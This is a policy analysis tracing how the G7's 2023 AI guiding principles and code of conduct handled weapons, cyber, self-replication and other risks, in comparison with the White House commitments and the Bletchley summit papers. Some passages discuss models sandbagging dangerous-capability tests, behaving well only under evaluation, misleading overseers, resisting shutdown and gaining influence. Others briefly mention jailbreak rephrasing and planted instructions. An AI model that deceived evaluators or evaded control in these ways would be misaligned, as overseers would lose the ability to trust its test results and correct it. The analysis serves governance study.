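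The reply explains how the weapons items could have entered the code without broad demand for them. It does not show that the G7 began the process because of such risks, since the governments had chosen their subject by May and confirmed it in June. The ministers had also left room to add to that subject, calling their planned framework a "living document" and writing that their approach would have to adapt as the risks changed.

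## The guiding principles, from first list to final text

When the G7's digital ministers met on 7 September 2023, they also published a first list of ten one-line points that guiding principles for developers "could include". Most of the points came from the White House. In October, officials expanded the list into a draft of eleven principles, with some explanation under each, and the leaders published the final text on 30 October. Comparing the three versions shows when language about severe risks was added and, in one case, later removed.

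### Ten points and eight commitments

Eight of the ten points in the G7 ministers' statement match the eight White House commitments of July one for one, though in a different order.

| Ministers' point, 7 September | White House commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety measures and societal risks before release | 1 (testing) | no mention of testing, misuse or national security |
| 2. Finding and fixing flaws after release | 4 (rewards for reporting flaws) | no mention of outsiders or rewards |
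| 3. Public reports on capabilities, limits and uses | 6 (public reports) | almost none |
| 4. Sharing information | 2 (sharing information) | adds civil society and academia, leaves out dangerous capabilities |
| 5. Risk management plans, privacy and governance policies | none | new |
| 6. Security controls | 3 (protecting model weights) | no mention of model weights |
| 7. Watermarks and similar techniques | 5 (watermarks) | covers all AI-generated content, not only audio and images |
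| 8. Research on risks | 7 (research on societal risks) | adds environmental and safety risks |
| 9. AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8 (AI for social problems) | "advanced" systems instead of frontier ones |
| 10. Technical standards | none | new |

The ministers' list matches the White House commitments too closely to be a coincidence. Its third point, for example, asks for reports on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", an unusual phrase that also appears in a summary of the commitments published by CDIA, a trade association for American credit-reporting companies. Blinken and Raimondo had said in July that they would bring the commitments to the G7, and seven weeks later they had largely succeeded.

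But the ministers' version left out nearly everything in the commitments about catastrophic risk. It omitted testing, the commitment under which the White House had listed weapons and self-replication. It also left out national security, dangerous capabilities, model weights and the word "frontier".

Condensing a long document to ten lines explains some of these omissions, and several of the missing items returned a month later. But the first commitment had listed misuse, societal risks and national security, and the ministers kept only societal risks. That fits the survey results available to them, in which governments worried mostly about disinformation, copyright and privacy.

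### What the October draft added

The second version is the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, which Japan's Cabinet Office posted for public comment. According to a Cabinet Office briefing, G7 officials reached basic agreement on it at an informal meeting in Kyoto on 9 October, during the UN's Internet Governance Forum. They had added an eleventh principle, on data, and several introductory paragraphs.

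Officials had also gone back to the American text for detail, adding red-teaming as a way of testing and model weights as something to secure. Under the second principle, the G7 encouraged "third-party and user discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Apart from the mention of users, this is the White House's wording, as reproduced in JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. In the eighth principle, on research, officials replaced environmental risks with security risks.

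The October draft is also where the general clauses on risk first appeared. These clauses name no catastrophic risk, but they are broad enough to cover one. In the final text they are as follows:

- Organizations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism, enable criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks" to safety and security. A model that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would fall under this, and so would one that helped a criminal shut down a hospital network.
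- Developers should test and correct their systems so that these "do not pose unreasonable risks". This could cover any danger at all, including loss of control, but the G7 didn't explain who decides what is reasonable.
- After release, organizations should monitor for "emerging risks and misuse".
- Developers should share information on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and on attempts to get round safeguards. The word "unintended" makes this the closest the principles come to self-replication, which nobody would design into a product.
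- Security measures may include protecting model weights. The obvious purpose is to stop thieves, who could retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. The same measures would make it harder for a model to copy itself, though there is no sign that the drafters had this in mind.

The clauses on dangerous capabilities and model weights have clear American precedents. The clause on terrorism matches none of the eight commitments, so either another government supplied it or officials wrote it themselves.

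Unlike a list, a general clause also covers dangers nobody has thought of yet, but a developer can comply with it without looking for the worst dangers. A company that tested its chatbot for insults and leaks of personal data, and fixed what it found, could say in good faith that it had dealt with unreasonable risks. Phrases such as "for example", "as appropriate" or "may include" also weaken most of the clauses.

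All five clauses are in the introduction or the explanatory paragraphs, and none is in a heading. This mattered in December, when the G7's wider version, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, left them out and only encouraged readers to look up the October text.

The dates help show how far frontier safety drove the process. In early September the G7's points had no language that clearly pointed to severe misuse. By 9 October, three weeks before the Bletchley summit, officials had agreed on several such clauses, so the clauses were not added at the last minute. But the G7 had already chosen its subject, asked governments about their priorities and published a first list without them.

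### Three consultations

The EU, the United States and Japan each held a short consultation on the draft. EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023) describes the European Commission's Věra Jourová travelling to Kyoto partly to launch the EU consultation. It ran from 13 to 20 October.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2023) published the Commission's questionnaire with its own answers. The Commission asked which organizations the principles should apply to, how important each principle was on a scale of one to five, who should monitor compliance, and what respondents would add or change. It did not ask about any particular risk. The answers were to inform the EU's position in the G7 talks and would not affect the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated.

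The US Departments of State and Commerce, together with the Patent and Trademark Office, asked for comments on the draft, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). Raimondo, the commerce secretary, presented the draft as a safety measure that would hold developers to "a high standard of safety wherever they operate". She had also taken part in the 12 September event where eight more companies signed the American commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

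Japan's consultation could not have affected the final principles much, because it closed six days after the leaders published them. It ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023). The Cabinet Office planned to use the comments for the December framework instead.

Of the organizations that published their answers, EY came closest to raising catastrophic risk by name. It wanted independent experts to check developers' self-reports in "some high-risk and 'frontier' risk cases", and to certify that the developers were following the principles. EY sells assurance services, so it would stand to gain from such a rule, but the proposal also addresses a real weakness in self-reporting, because developers have an obvious reason to be lenient when they grade their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

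In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, Shrishak (2023) proposed on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the introduction's sentence against harmful systems, including those that facilitate terrorism, become a separate principle. He also proposed that organizations withdraw a system from the market if they could not make it safe, and that they disclose near misses as well as serious incidents. Near misses are especially relevant to catastrophic risks because they are the best evidence available about disasters that have never happened.

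In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, written on behalf of the group Connected by Data, Davies asked for a principle on involving affected communities. He also wanted mandatory public disclosure of incidents and a firm commitment to share information, instead of a promise to "work towards" sharing it. He had space to discuss only some of the principles and chose those about people's everyday dealings with AI, leaving out four others, including those on security, research into risks and data.

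Industry mostly wanted the principles to cover less. SIIA, the American trade association for software and information companies, asked the G7 in its *Feedback on the G7 International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023) to adopt the White House's scope, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. It also objected to the sentence on terrorism and criminal misuse. It argued that a hammer can mend a chair or injure someone, and that no developer can guard against every improper use. SIIA proposed that, for developers, the sentence apply only to systems they could "reasonably" expect to cause such harm.

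That point is fair for ordinary misuse but weaker for weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, so developers could foresee this misuse. Even SIIA's narrower wording would cover a company that found such a danger in its own tests and released the model anyway.

Ten days after the final text was published, BSA, another software industry group, responded with its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023). BSA asked the G7 to limit "advanced AI systems" to the most capable models that pose a high risk of harm. It also wanted the reference to independent external testing removed, because outside testers might learn trade secrets. Yet four of its members, Adobe, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, had promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models. The two positions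 are compatible, because the promise to the White House covered far fewer models.

*Draft G7 Guiding principles for organizations developing advanced AI systems* is a response from outside the G7. Mengersen, Orth and colleagues responded from a university in Queensland, on the grounds that AI systems have effects regardless of where they are physically located.

None of the responses from EY, Shrishak, Davies, SIIA and BSA mentions weapons of mass destruction or self-replication. This is a small sample, and respondents who publish their submissions may not be typical. The draft did not name these risks either, which is probably part of the reason the responses left them out.

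### Changes in the final text

The G7 made dozens of small edits between the October draft and the text of 30 October. Some increase the principles' focus on catastrophic risk, and others reduce it.

The scope narrowed from "advanced AI systems" in the draft to "the most advanced AI systems" in the final text. SIIA had asked for something similar, though the G7 did not adopt the White House's comparison with the industry frontier. In November, BSA still considered the term undefined. The change focuses the principles on the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities, but without a threshold it is hard to say which models it excluded.

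The G7 added "evaluation reports" to the information that developers should share with each other, with governments and with researchers. None of the five responses had asked for this, but it is probably the most useful addition for severe risks. A developer can share "information on security and safety risks" by describing its concerns. A proper evaluation report also describes which tests the developer ran and how the model did, so a reader can notice if nobody tested whether the model could help with weapons. The G7 also removed a comma, changing "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities" to "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". The draft could be read as asking for information on three sorts of capability, of which only one was dangerous.

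In the first principle, the aim of testing changed from the "robustness, safety and security" of systems to their "trustworthiness, safety and security". Robustness means that a system keeps working as it should under unusual conditions or attack, and engineers can test for it, for instance by trying to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Trustworthiness is broader and usually includes robustness along with fairness, privacy and openness. The change makes the instruction a little vaguer, but it may have been made only for consistency, since the first sentence of the principles already used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Robustness was never a term for catastrophic risk anyway, because a perfectly robust model can still reliably help someone build a weapon.

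The introduction's sentence on unacceptable systems went through more changes than most. In the Cabinet Office draft, organizations should not develop or deploy systems "that violate human rights", undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism and so on. Another copy from October, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), hosted by the German publisher Table.Media, has leftover words from editing and refers instead to systems "used to commit human rights violations or abuses". The final text has neither phrase, though it still mentions "substantial risks" to human rights. Officials evidently had trouble agreeing on whether a system can violate human rights or only a person using it.

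The outcome also affects the clause on terrorism. The draft said organizations should not build *systems that* facilitate terrorism, while the final text says they should not develop or deploy systems *in a way that* facilitates it. The new wording emphasizes the developer's conduct more, which is roughly what SIIA wanted. The sentence is no longer grammatical ("in a way that undermines democratic values, are particularly harmful"), so somebody probably changed it late and in a hurry.

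Elsewhere the G7 added qualifications, asking organizations to have processes to reduce risks "where feasible" throughout a system's life and to label AI-generated content "where technically feasible". SIIA had warned that techniques for labelling text were not yet reliable. The G7 took up none of the main requests from Shrishak, Davies or EY. These choices may reflect governments' own caution rather than industry influence, and the G7 also made the text more demanding by adding evaluation reports.

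### From harmful capabilities to harmful biases

The G7 changed the eleventh principle the most. In the October draft, its heading was "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". Under it, organizations "should commit" to safeguards, especially before and during training, on personal data, material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities".

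The last of these phrases could have had real consequences. A language model learns what it can do largely from its training data, so removing detailed papers on making pathogens more dangerous, or collections of working attack software, should make the model less able to help with either. Controlling the data can prevent a dangerous ability from forming. Red-teaming finds the ability after the model has acquired it, and refusals and filters only hide it, so someone who steals the weights or gets round the safeguards can still use it. Removing data may also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who may need the same papers, and the model may work out from other sources what the developer removed. But this was the only measure in the draft that applied specifically to dangerous knowledge before a model had learned it.

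The phrase was also vague, since it could have referred to abusive images or extremist propaganda as easily as to biology. Still, "capabilities" means things a model can do, and by 2023 it was the usual word among people who tested models for weapons and cyber risks.

In the final text, the heading is "Implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property", and the main sentence encourages organizations to manage the quality of their data "to mitigate against harmful biases". "Controls and audits" became "measures", "should commit" became "are encouraged", and harmful capabilities became harmful biases. Bias is a serious problem, but it is different from harmful capabilities, since a developer could remove every unfair pattern from its data and still leave in the instructions for a nerve agent.

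Copyright is the most likely reason for the rewrite. The ministers had promised in September to keep considering intellectual property and data protection as part of the principles, and they evidently meant to do so through the eleventh principle. The Yomiuri Shimbun's report on the draft, published by Asia News Network as *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), highlighted copyright protection among other items. SIIA asked for changes to the principle because courts were still deciding whether developers could train on protected works. It wanted the G7 to say only that companies should comply with existing law, and it did not object to the words on harmful capabilities. EY wanted the principle to be stricter, with some kinds of data monitored and traceable.

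If copyright was the problem, officials may have replaced the whole sentence to end the dispute, removing the harmful capabilities along with it. That would explain why the safeguards on personal data and copyright disappeared from the same sentence and returned as a general phrase in the heading. It would not explain why the new text mentions bias, when officials could have kept the harmful capabilities and deleted the other two items. Perhaps a government wanted bias mentioned somewhere, since the draft covered it only through a general call for fairness and non-discrimination. The G7 published no reasons for its edits, so this is a guess.

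BSA later called even the new version unnecessary, because existing law already covered personal data and intellectual property. That objection would have been weaker against the October wording, because privacy and copyright law protect the people whose data a developer uses and were not written to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

The G7 was still interested in dangerous capabilities. In the code of conduct it published on the same day, it asks developers to consider weapons and self-replication when they test. But testing comes after at least some of the training, and the final principles omit the earlier request that developers keep dangerous material out of training data.

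## The code of conduct and its list of seven risks

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, the first of which is to test systems in secure environments and at several points in their life, especially before release. Developers should use independent outside testers as well as their own staff, keep records of datasets and decisions so that they can trace a fault to its source, and act on what they find. The list of seven risks follows these instructions.

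The first five items follow the White House commitments of July 2023 in the same order and mostly in the same words. The code keeps the American remark that cyber capabilities have defensive uses, and the quotation marks around self-replication. A copying error removed the comma between "design" and "acquisition", leaving the meaningless phrase "design acquisition".

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
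|---|---|---|
| Weapons | biological, chemical, radiological | adds nuclear, and "non-state actors" |
| Computer attacks | "cyber capabilities" that "aid" them | "offensive cyber capabilities" that "enable" them |
| Physical harm | tool use, control of physical systems | same, under "health and/or Safety"; adds critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | models copying themselves | adds training other models |
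| Societal risks | bias, discrimination | adds harm to individuals and communities, breaches of law |
| Democracy and human rights | no such item | disinformation, harm to privacy |
| Chain reaction | no such item | harm to a whole city, field or community |
| Duty | "significant attention" | attention "as appropriate" |

### Weapons and computer attacks

In the first item, the G7 distinguished four stages at which AI might help someone who wants a weapon: development, design, acquisition and use. How much a model could help depends on the weapon. The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no language model can supply. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is simple to design, and the main difficulty is again getting the material. Making pathogens and nerve agents depends more on knowledge and laboratory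 skill, so a model can help more. Adding nuclear weapons completed the usual set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it probably did not add much to what developers would find.

To test for this risk, a developer has to measure how much its model adds to what people can already do, which testers call "uplift". One way is to give the same planning task to two groups, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and ask experts to compare the results. The group with the model should use a version without safeguards, because refusals are unreliable. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers turned refused requests into equivalent ones that the models answered. For nuclear weapons, a company would also need a government's help, since it can't easily grade answers about secret designs.

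The G7's mention of non-state actors affects who should take part in the test. A state can hire weapons scientists, so a model with the knowledge of a good graduate student gives it very little. The same model could greatly help a small group with no scientists, so a developer should test with novices. But the G7 wrote "including" non-state actors, which means states are covered too, so the developer should also check whether the model helps trained people with the hardest steps.

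The G7 prescribed no method for any of this, and governments still have no common one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports some early work on shared testing platforms and joint exercises, but says that only a limited number of countries are exploring unified standards for CBRN tests.

The second item lists the stages of a computer attack: finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and using that code against a real target. A developer can test each stage by putting the model in a sealed network of software with known flaws and recording how far it gets. The result is harder to interpret than in the case of weapons, because the G7 accepted that such capabilities might be "appropriate to include in a system". Even a perfect score is therefore not in itself a reason to withhold the model. The developer has to judge whether attackers or defenders would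 benefit first, which depends on how quickly people repair their software. No test of the model can measure that.

Changing "aid" to "enable" slightly narrows the item on a strict reading, because a tool that only saves an expert hacker some time aids an attack without enabling it. Probably no one intended the distinction.

### Physical systems, copies and new models

The White House's third area was the effect of connecting a model to tools and other systems. The G7 made this an example under a broader heading, risks to health and safety, which also covers harms that don't involve tools, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

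The more serious risk comes from the model's use of tools. If a waterworks lets a model adjust the dose of chlorine, the model could misread a sensor or follow an instruction that an intruder has planted. The same model would be harmless in a chat window. A developer therefore has to test the whole product, with its tools and permissions, preferably in a simulation of the plant. But a company that sells general access to a model often doesn't know what its customers will connect it to. It can test some likely combinations and forbid others in its terms of use. The waterworks is in a better position to test the rest, but the code is not addressed to waterworks.

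To check for self-replication, the developer would have to run tests like those ARC had tried on GPT-4. The G7 added "training other models" to this item without explaining it. The alarming interpretation is that a model might design and train a successor by itself, passing on its faults or producing a more capable system before people had checked the first one. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already listed the ability to build new AI systems as one of nine dangerous capabilities, separate from self-proliferation.

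The phrase could also refer to using one model's output as training data for another, which companies commonly did by 2023. Bias and errors can spread this way, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that large amounts of unlabelled AI-generated content can make later models worse. To test for this, a developer would compare a model trained on AI output with one trained on human writing. Testing whether a model can train another unaided would instead involve giving it a computing budget and seeing whether it could produce a working model. Officials more likely meant this second ability, since they put the phrase beside self-replication.

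### Societal harms and the chain reaction

Bias is the easiest of the seven risks to test for. A developer can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether it treats them differently. The G7 added a second kind of societal risk, that a model could "lead to violation of applicable legal frameworks", in particular on privacy. This is much harder to test for because an answer containing someone's personal details may be lawful in one G7 country and unlawful in another, so the developer needs legal advice to judge it.

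The sixth item, on democratic values and human rights, is new. Its inclusion makes sense because every government in the summer survey had named disinformation, which the White House had left out of its five areas. Testers can examine how readily a model writes a false news report or tailors a message to a particular group of voters. These tests show how easily someone could produce disinformation, but not whether anyone would believe it. That depends on the platforms that carry it and the politics of the country, and often becomes clear only after the model is released. Harm to privacy appears in both this item and the fifth, which suggests that officials combined wording from more than one government and didn't remove the repetition.

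The seventh item is the risk that "a particular event could lead to a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, "an entire domain activity" or an entire community. Unlike the other items, it describes how harm might spread and how far, but not what would start it.

One plausible path is shared dependence. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, a faulty update could cause the same mistake in all of them at the same time, whereas their errors would normally be unrelated. Banks that relied on one model might all sell at once. To find this risk, a developer would have to know who depends on its model and for what, which few developers of general-purpose models do. It would then have to run exercises that simulate a failure and test whether customers can carry on without the model. Questioning the model would not reveal the risk.

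The scale is also odd, because "up to an entire city" sounds like an upper limit, yet a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, both possible results of the first item, could do far more damage. "An entire domain activity" might be worldwide, as with aviation or banking. So the item covers very large accidents, but officials do not seem to have been considering threats to humanity as a whole.

The item's origin is unclear. Nothing like it appears in the White House commitments, the ministers' September statement or the published descriptions of the OECD survey. The phrase "domain activity" looks like a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*, an ordinary term for a line of work, so a French speaker may have written it. That would not show who proposed it, because France, Canada and the EU institutions all have French-speaking officials. The EU later reused the item in its AI Act.

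### A weaker duty that covers more models

The companies that signed the American commitments promised to "give significant attention" to the five areas, whereas the G7 wrote that organizations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate".

The words "as appropriate" can mean that a developer may skip a risk that doesn't apply to its product. That is reasonable, and the White House had added a similar qualification in September. But they can also mean that a developer may give a relevant risk as little attention as it likes. The G7 did not say which meaning it intended or who decides what is appropriate.

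"Attention" sets a weak requirement in both texts, because a company can meet it by discussing a risk in a meeting. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even when a company runs tests, saying a model passed red-teaming is not enough, because the result often depends on how thorough the testers were. They propose standard benchmarks and formal qualifications for testers, with the qualifications modelled on those that armed forces require for handling weapons. The nearest equivalent in the code is in the tenth action, where the G7 encouraged developers to work with standards bodies on testing methods.

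The difference in wording could matter in court. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024) notes that the American commitments, although voluntary, may have become enforceable once companies made them in public. The US Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive business practices, and it has acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A company that publicly endorsed the G7 code might face the same enforcement, but it could defend itself much more easily by saying that it had given a risk whatever attention it thought appropriate.

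In other ways, the G7 asked for more than the White House had. The code covers models already in use, which the July commitments did not. The G7 also asked for tests at several stages, while the White House tied its testing programme to major public releases. The code partly addresses Ee and O'Brien's complaint that the American commitments did not tie a model's release to its test results. It says developers should apply "appropriate mitigation" to the risks they identify, and commits them to working with others on measures against the seven listed risks, "in particular systemic risks". The G7 didn't define systemic risks, but the chain reaction is presumably one.

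### What the G7 left out

No item covers loss of control, which the White House had not listed either. The list also omits deception by a model, such as behaving well only because it recognises that it is being tested, or giving false reasons for what it did. Deception deserves a separate item because it could make the tests for the other seven risks unreliable. If a developer asks a model to exploit a software flaw and it fails on purpose, the developer has learned little from the test. Shevlane and colleagues had included deception in their list of dangerous capabilities five months earlier, so the idea was not too new for the drafters to include, but in 2023 it probably looked speculative to most digital policy officials.

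The G7 set no capability thresholds either. A threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Without one, the developer decides what a worrying test result means after seeing it, by which time it has spent a great deal on the model and may have announced a launch date. Anthropic had adopted a policy with thresholds in September 2023. Researchers are still working on how to measure them, as the title of *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) indicates. Eight governments could hardly have agreed on numbers within a few weeks, but they could have asked each developer to set its own.

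Fourth, the code includes no duty to stop. Its preamble comes closest, with a sentence on terrorism, criminal misuse and substantial risks that also appears, in slightly different words, in the guiding principles. But the G7 named no test result that would trigger the sentence, and it did not ask developers to halt training, withdraw a released model or make sure they could switch one off. The preamble's wording is also a little weaker, because it says "promote criminal misuse" where the principles say "enable criminal misuse". A model can enable fraud by making it easier, even if its developer does nothing to promote it.

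At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies went further than the code by promising to halt work on a model whose risks they could not contain. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) calls this promise a "kill switch". The promise was also voluntary, so the code's voluntary status doesn't explain why the G7 asked for nothing similar.

### Self-replication as a substitute for loss of control

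The G7 arguably did cover loss of control, under the name of self-replication. A model able to spread unnoticed to unknown computers would be hard to control in other ways too. Self-replication is also concrete, and testers had already tried to measure it, so an official who wanted to raise loss of control without sounding like science fiction could well have chosen that term.

In two other items, the G7 asked developers to consider interference with critical infrastructure and chain reactions, both of which a system out of control might cause. It also wrote that tests should look for risks "whether accidental or intentional", so developers can't ignore dangers that involve no malicious user.

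But loss of control can occur without self-replication. A model that runs a power grid might become so necessary that nobody dares to switch it off. Another might mislead the staff who check its work. A test for self-replication would miss both problems, because in each case there is only one copy, running on its owner's computers with the owner's permission.

Tests for self-replication and tests for loss of control also measure different things. Self-replication is an ability, while loss of control also depends on the tendencies that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test, and on whether the people in charge would notice a problem and could intervene. Their ability to intervene depends partly on the company's staff and procedures. A developer could work through all seven items in good faith without trying to find out whether its model would accept being shut down. The self-replication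 item is therefore a poor substitute for one on loss of control, although it did give developers who were already worried about control a G7 text to cite.

### The other ten actions

The code of conduct mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by AI and self-replication only in the first of its eleven actions. It mentions privacy in five actions and bias in four. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because three other actions would help with severe risks without naming them.

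The third action covers public reporting. The White House had asked companies to publish their safety evaluations, as far as they responsibly could, including in areas "such as dangerous capabilities". The G7 dropped that phrase and asked for details of tests for "potential safety, security, and societal risks" and risks to human rights, along with the results of red-teaming. A company that had tested its model for help with bioweapons should therefore publish something about it. But if its report didn't mention weapons, readers could not tell whether the company had not run the test or had withheld the results.

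The fourth action, on sharing information with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society, covers dangerous capabilities. There is good reason to discuss these in private, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help someone else. But the G7 asked for this only "as appropriate", which left the decision to companies' judgement, and added that the sharing should protect intellectual property. On the same day, President Biden signed an executive order with firmer terms. Schildkraut and Millar explain that it required developers of the most powerful models to notify the US government when training one and to hand over safety test results before release.

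In the sixth action, on security, much of the wording on model weights is again American in origin. The G7 repeated that developers should store and handle weights in "an appropriately secure environment" and guard against insiders as carefully as they protect their most valuable trade secrets. It added references to physical security, servers, algorithms and datasets. It also kept the phrase "unsanctioned release", which allows a company to choose to publish its weights. Paul Scharre had criticised this gap in July.

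The code's attention to societal risks is clearest in its eighth action, on research. After a general reference to safety, security and "key risks", the G7 named the priorities: democratic values, human rights, children and vulnerable groups, intellectual property, privacy, bias, misinformation and disinformation, and information manipulation. It also mentioned environmental effects. A company could spend its whole safety budget on bias and copyright and still be working within these priorities.

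The corresponding White House commitment was already about bias, discrimination and privacy, so the G7's longer list does not show that it turned an American programme on frontier risks into a societal one. The change is clearer in the first action. The White House had supported its testing programme with research on AI safety, such as how to interpret a model's decisions and make it resist misuse. The G7 kept both topics and added bias, disinformation, fairness and transparency, so even the research attached to the weapons tests became partly societal.

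### Who wanted which risks

There is little direct evidence of which government asked for which item, so the wording is the best guide. Because the first five items are American in origin, the US government must at least have been content to include weapons and self-replication, and most likely proposed those items.

Two of the additions, nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure, may also have come from the United States. Christodorescu and colleagues mention both among the high-risk areas in Biden's executive order, so American officials were working on them while the G7 was finishing the code. This overlap doesn't prove an American origin, since any G7 government could have noticed that the July list lacked nuclear weapons. Japan had an obvious reason to notice, because it chaired the talks and had held the summit in Hiroshima.

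The European contribution is easier to see in the headings. Christodorescu and colleagues say the EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The G7 put the American item on tools under "health and/or Safety" and added an item on human rights. This fits Schildkraut and Millar's account of the negotiations, in which the EU reportedly wanted the code to follow the AI Act's requirements and the United States resisted. They give no source for this, and "requirements" may refer more to things like audits and documentation than to the choice of risks. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) gives risk audits and transparency as examples in its coverage of the joint EU–US plan for a code, which Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission announced on 31 May. In October, the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement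 on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the code as a complement to the EU's binding law. With that law nearly finished, the EU had less need to contest each item in a voluntary text.

Reports from the other capitals add little about individual risks. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), which relied on government sources, reported that the agreement came while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting the United States to coordinate the next steps on AI. His visit confirms that Washington was important to the talks, but the article doesn't explain what Wissing wanted. Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry led the G7 working group, according to CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024). He also chaired the OECD's committee on digital economy policy, so his background was in digital policy, like that of most officials who had answered the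 survey.

GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* reports that Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, gave disinformation as his example of AI's "dark side" in Paris in May 2024. The G7 leaders (2023) had been vaguer still in the statement they issued with the code, writing of protecting individuals, society and shared principles such as the rule of law. Politicians choose examples that their audience will recognise, so neither statement proves that Japan or anyone else was indifferent to weapons. But one might expect a leader who had fought to get self-replication into the code to mention it.

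The press also gave little attention to the weapons items. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) led with testing for "a range of potential risks", better cybersecurity and watermarks.

Scholars disagree about the balance, mainly because they look at different parts of the code. Christodorescu and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and the American defence research agency DARPA, concentrate on the list. They mention CBRN, cyber capabilities and self-replication in their summary of the first action, and they find the code unusually specific about who should do what. They group the code with the Bletchley declaration as a response to advances in general-purpose AI, but mention only Bletchley when discussing risks from a lack of control over AI systems.

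Habuka and Socol de la Osa work from the eleven headings, classing six actions as risk management, two as engagement with outsiders and three, including the one on research, as "ethical and societal considerations". Their short summary of the first action mentions safety, security and trustworthiness but not weapons. They value the process as a foundation for human rights, democracy and the rule of law as well as for safety. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* is a think-tank version of the same study with the same grouping, so it should not count as a second opinion. Schildkraut and Millar also leave the seven risks out of their summary of the eleven actions. They see the code as a set of general principles that mask a lack of agreement on how to regulate, and quote the G7's own line that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches". Their argument is persuasive about regulation,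 but governments that disagree about laws can still agree on what developers should test for.

Critics most concerned with societal harm were also dissatisfied. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the principles nor the code mentions gender, and that the code does not explicitly call for diverse development teams, although its general provisions could cover harms to women. Bias appears in four of the eleven actions, but children are the only group the G7 named as suffering from it.

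## The Bletchley Park summit and declaration

The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its two October texts. The government centred the summit on two risks, one of which was loss of control, which the G7 had not mentioned in either text.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, limited the discussion mainly to frontier AI. It defined this as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day, and added a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. It focused on the risks of misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to act in line with human intentions.

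Officials wrote that bias, misinformation and mass automation also mattered, but that existing international processes and national governments were best placed to deal with them. They listed the Hiroshima Process among the existing work on "other risks and harms".

That description is useful evidence of what the Hiroshima Process was for, because Britain belonged to the G7 and took part in the talks. British officials last updated the page on 31 October, the day after the G7 asked developers to test for weapons risks and self-replication, yet the page still described the Hiroshima Process as work on something else. But officials had a reason to exaggerate the difference, since a second forum on the same risks would have been hard to justify.

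### The British discussion papers

In the week before the summit, the UK government presented three papers on AI risk. One drew partly on intelligence assessments and covered generative AI up to 2025, and another set out scenarios for AI up to 2030. The main paper, *Frontier AI*, was not official policy. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises inflated claims about AI; and Paul Christiano, founder of ARC, which had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself.

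On misuse, officials wrote in the paper that current models had so far had a limited effect on biological and chemical risks. They thought it unclear whether the models added anything to an ordinary web search, because studies had not yet controlled for what people could find that way. In cybercrime, models already saved skilled attackers time but gave limited help to less skilled ones because the answers were often wrong.

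Officials went well beyond the G7 texts on loss of control, describing two ways it could happen. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at them, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or a system might act to gain influence, either because a malicious person told it to or because its training had given it a goal that nobody intended. Such a system would be dangerous only if it was disposed to reduce human control and capable enough to succeed when people tried to stop it.

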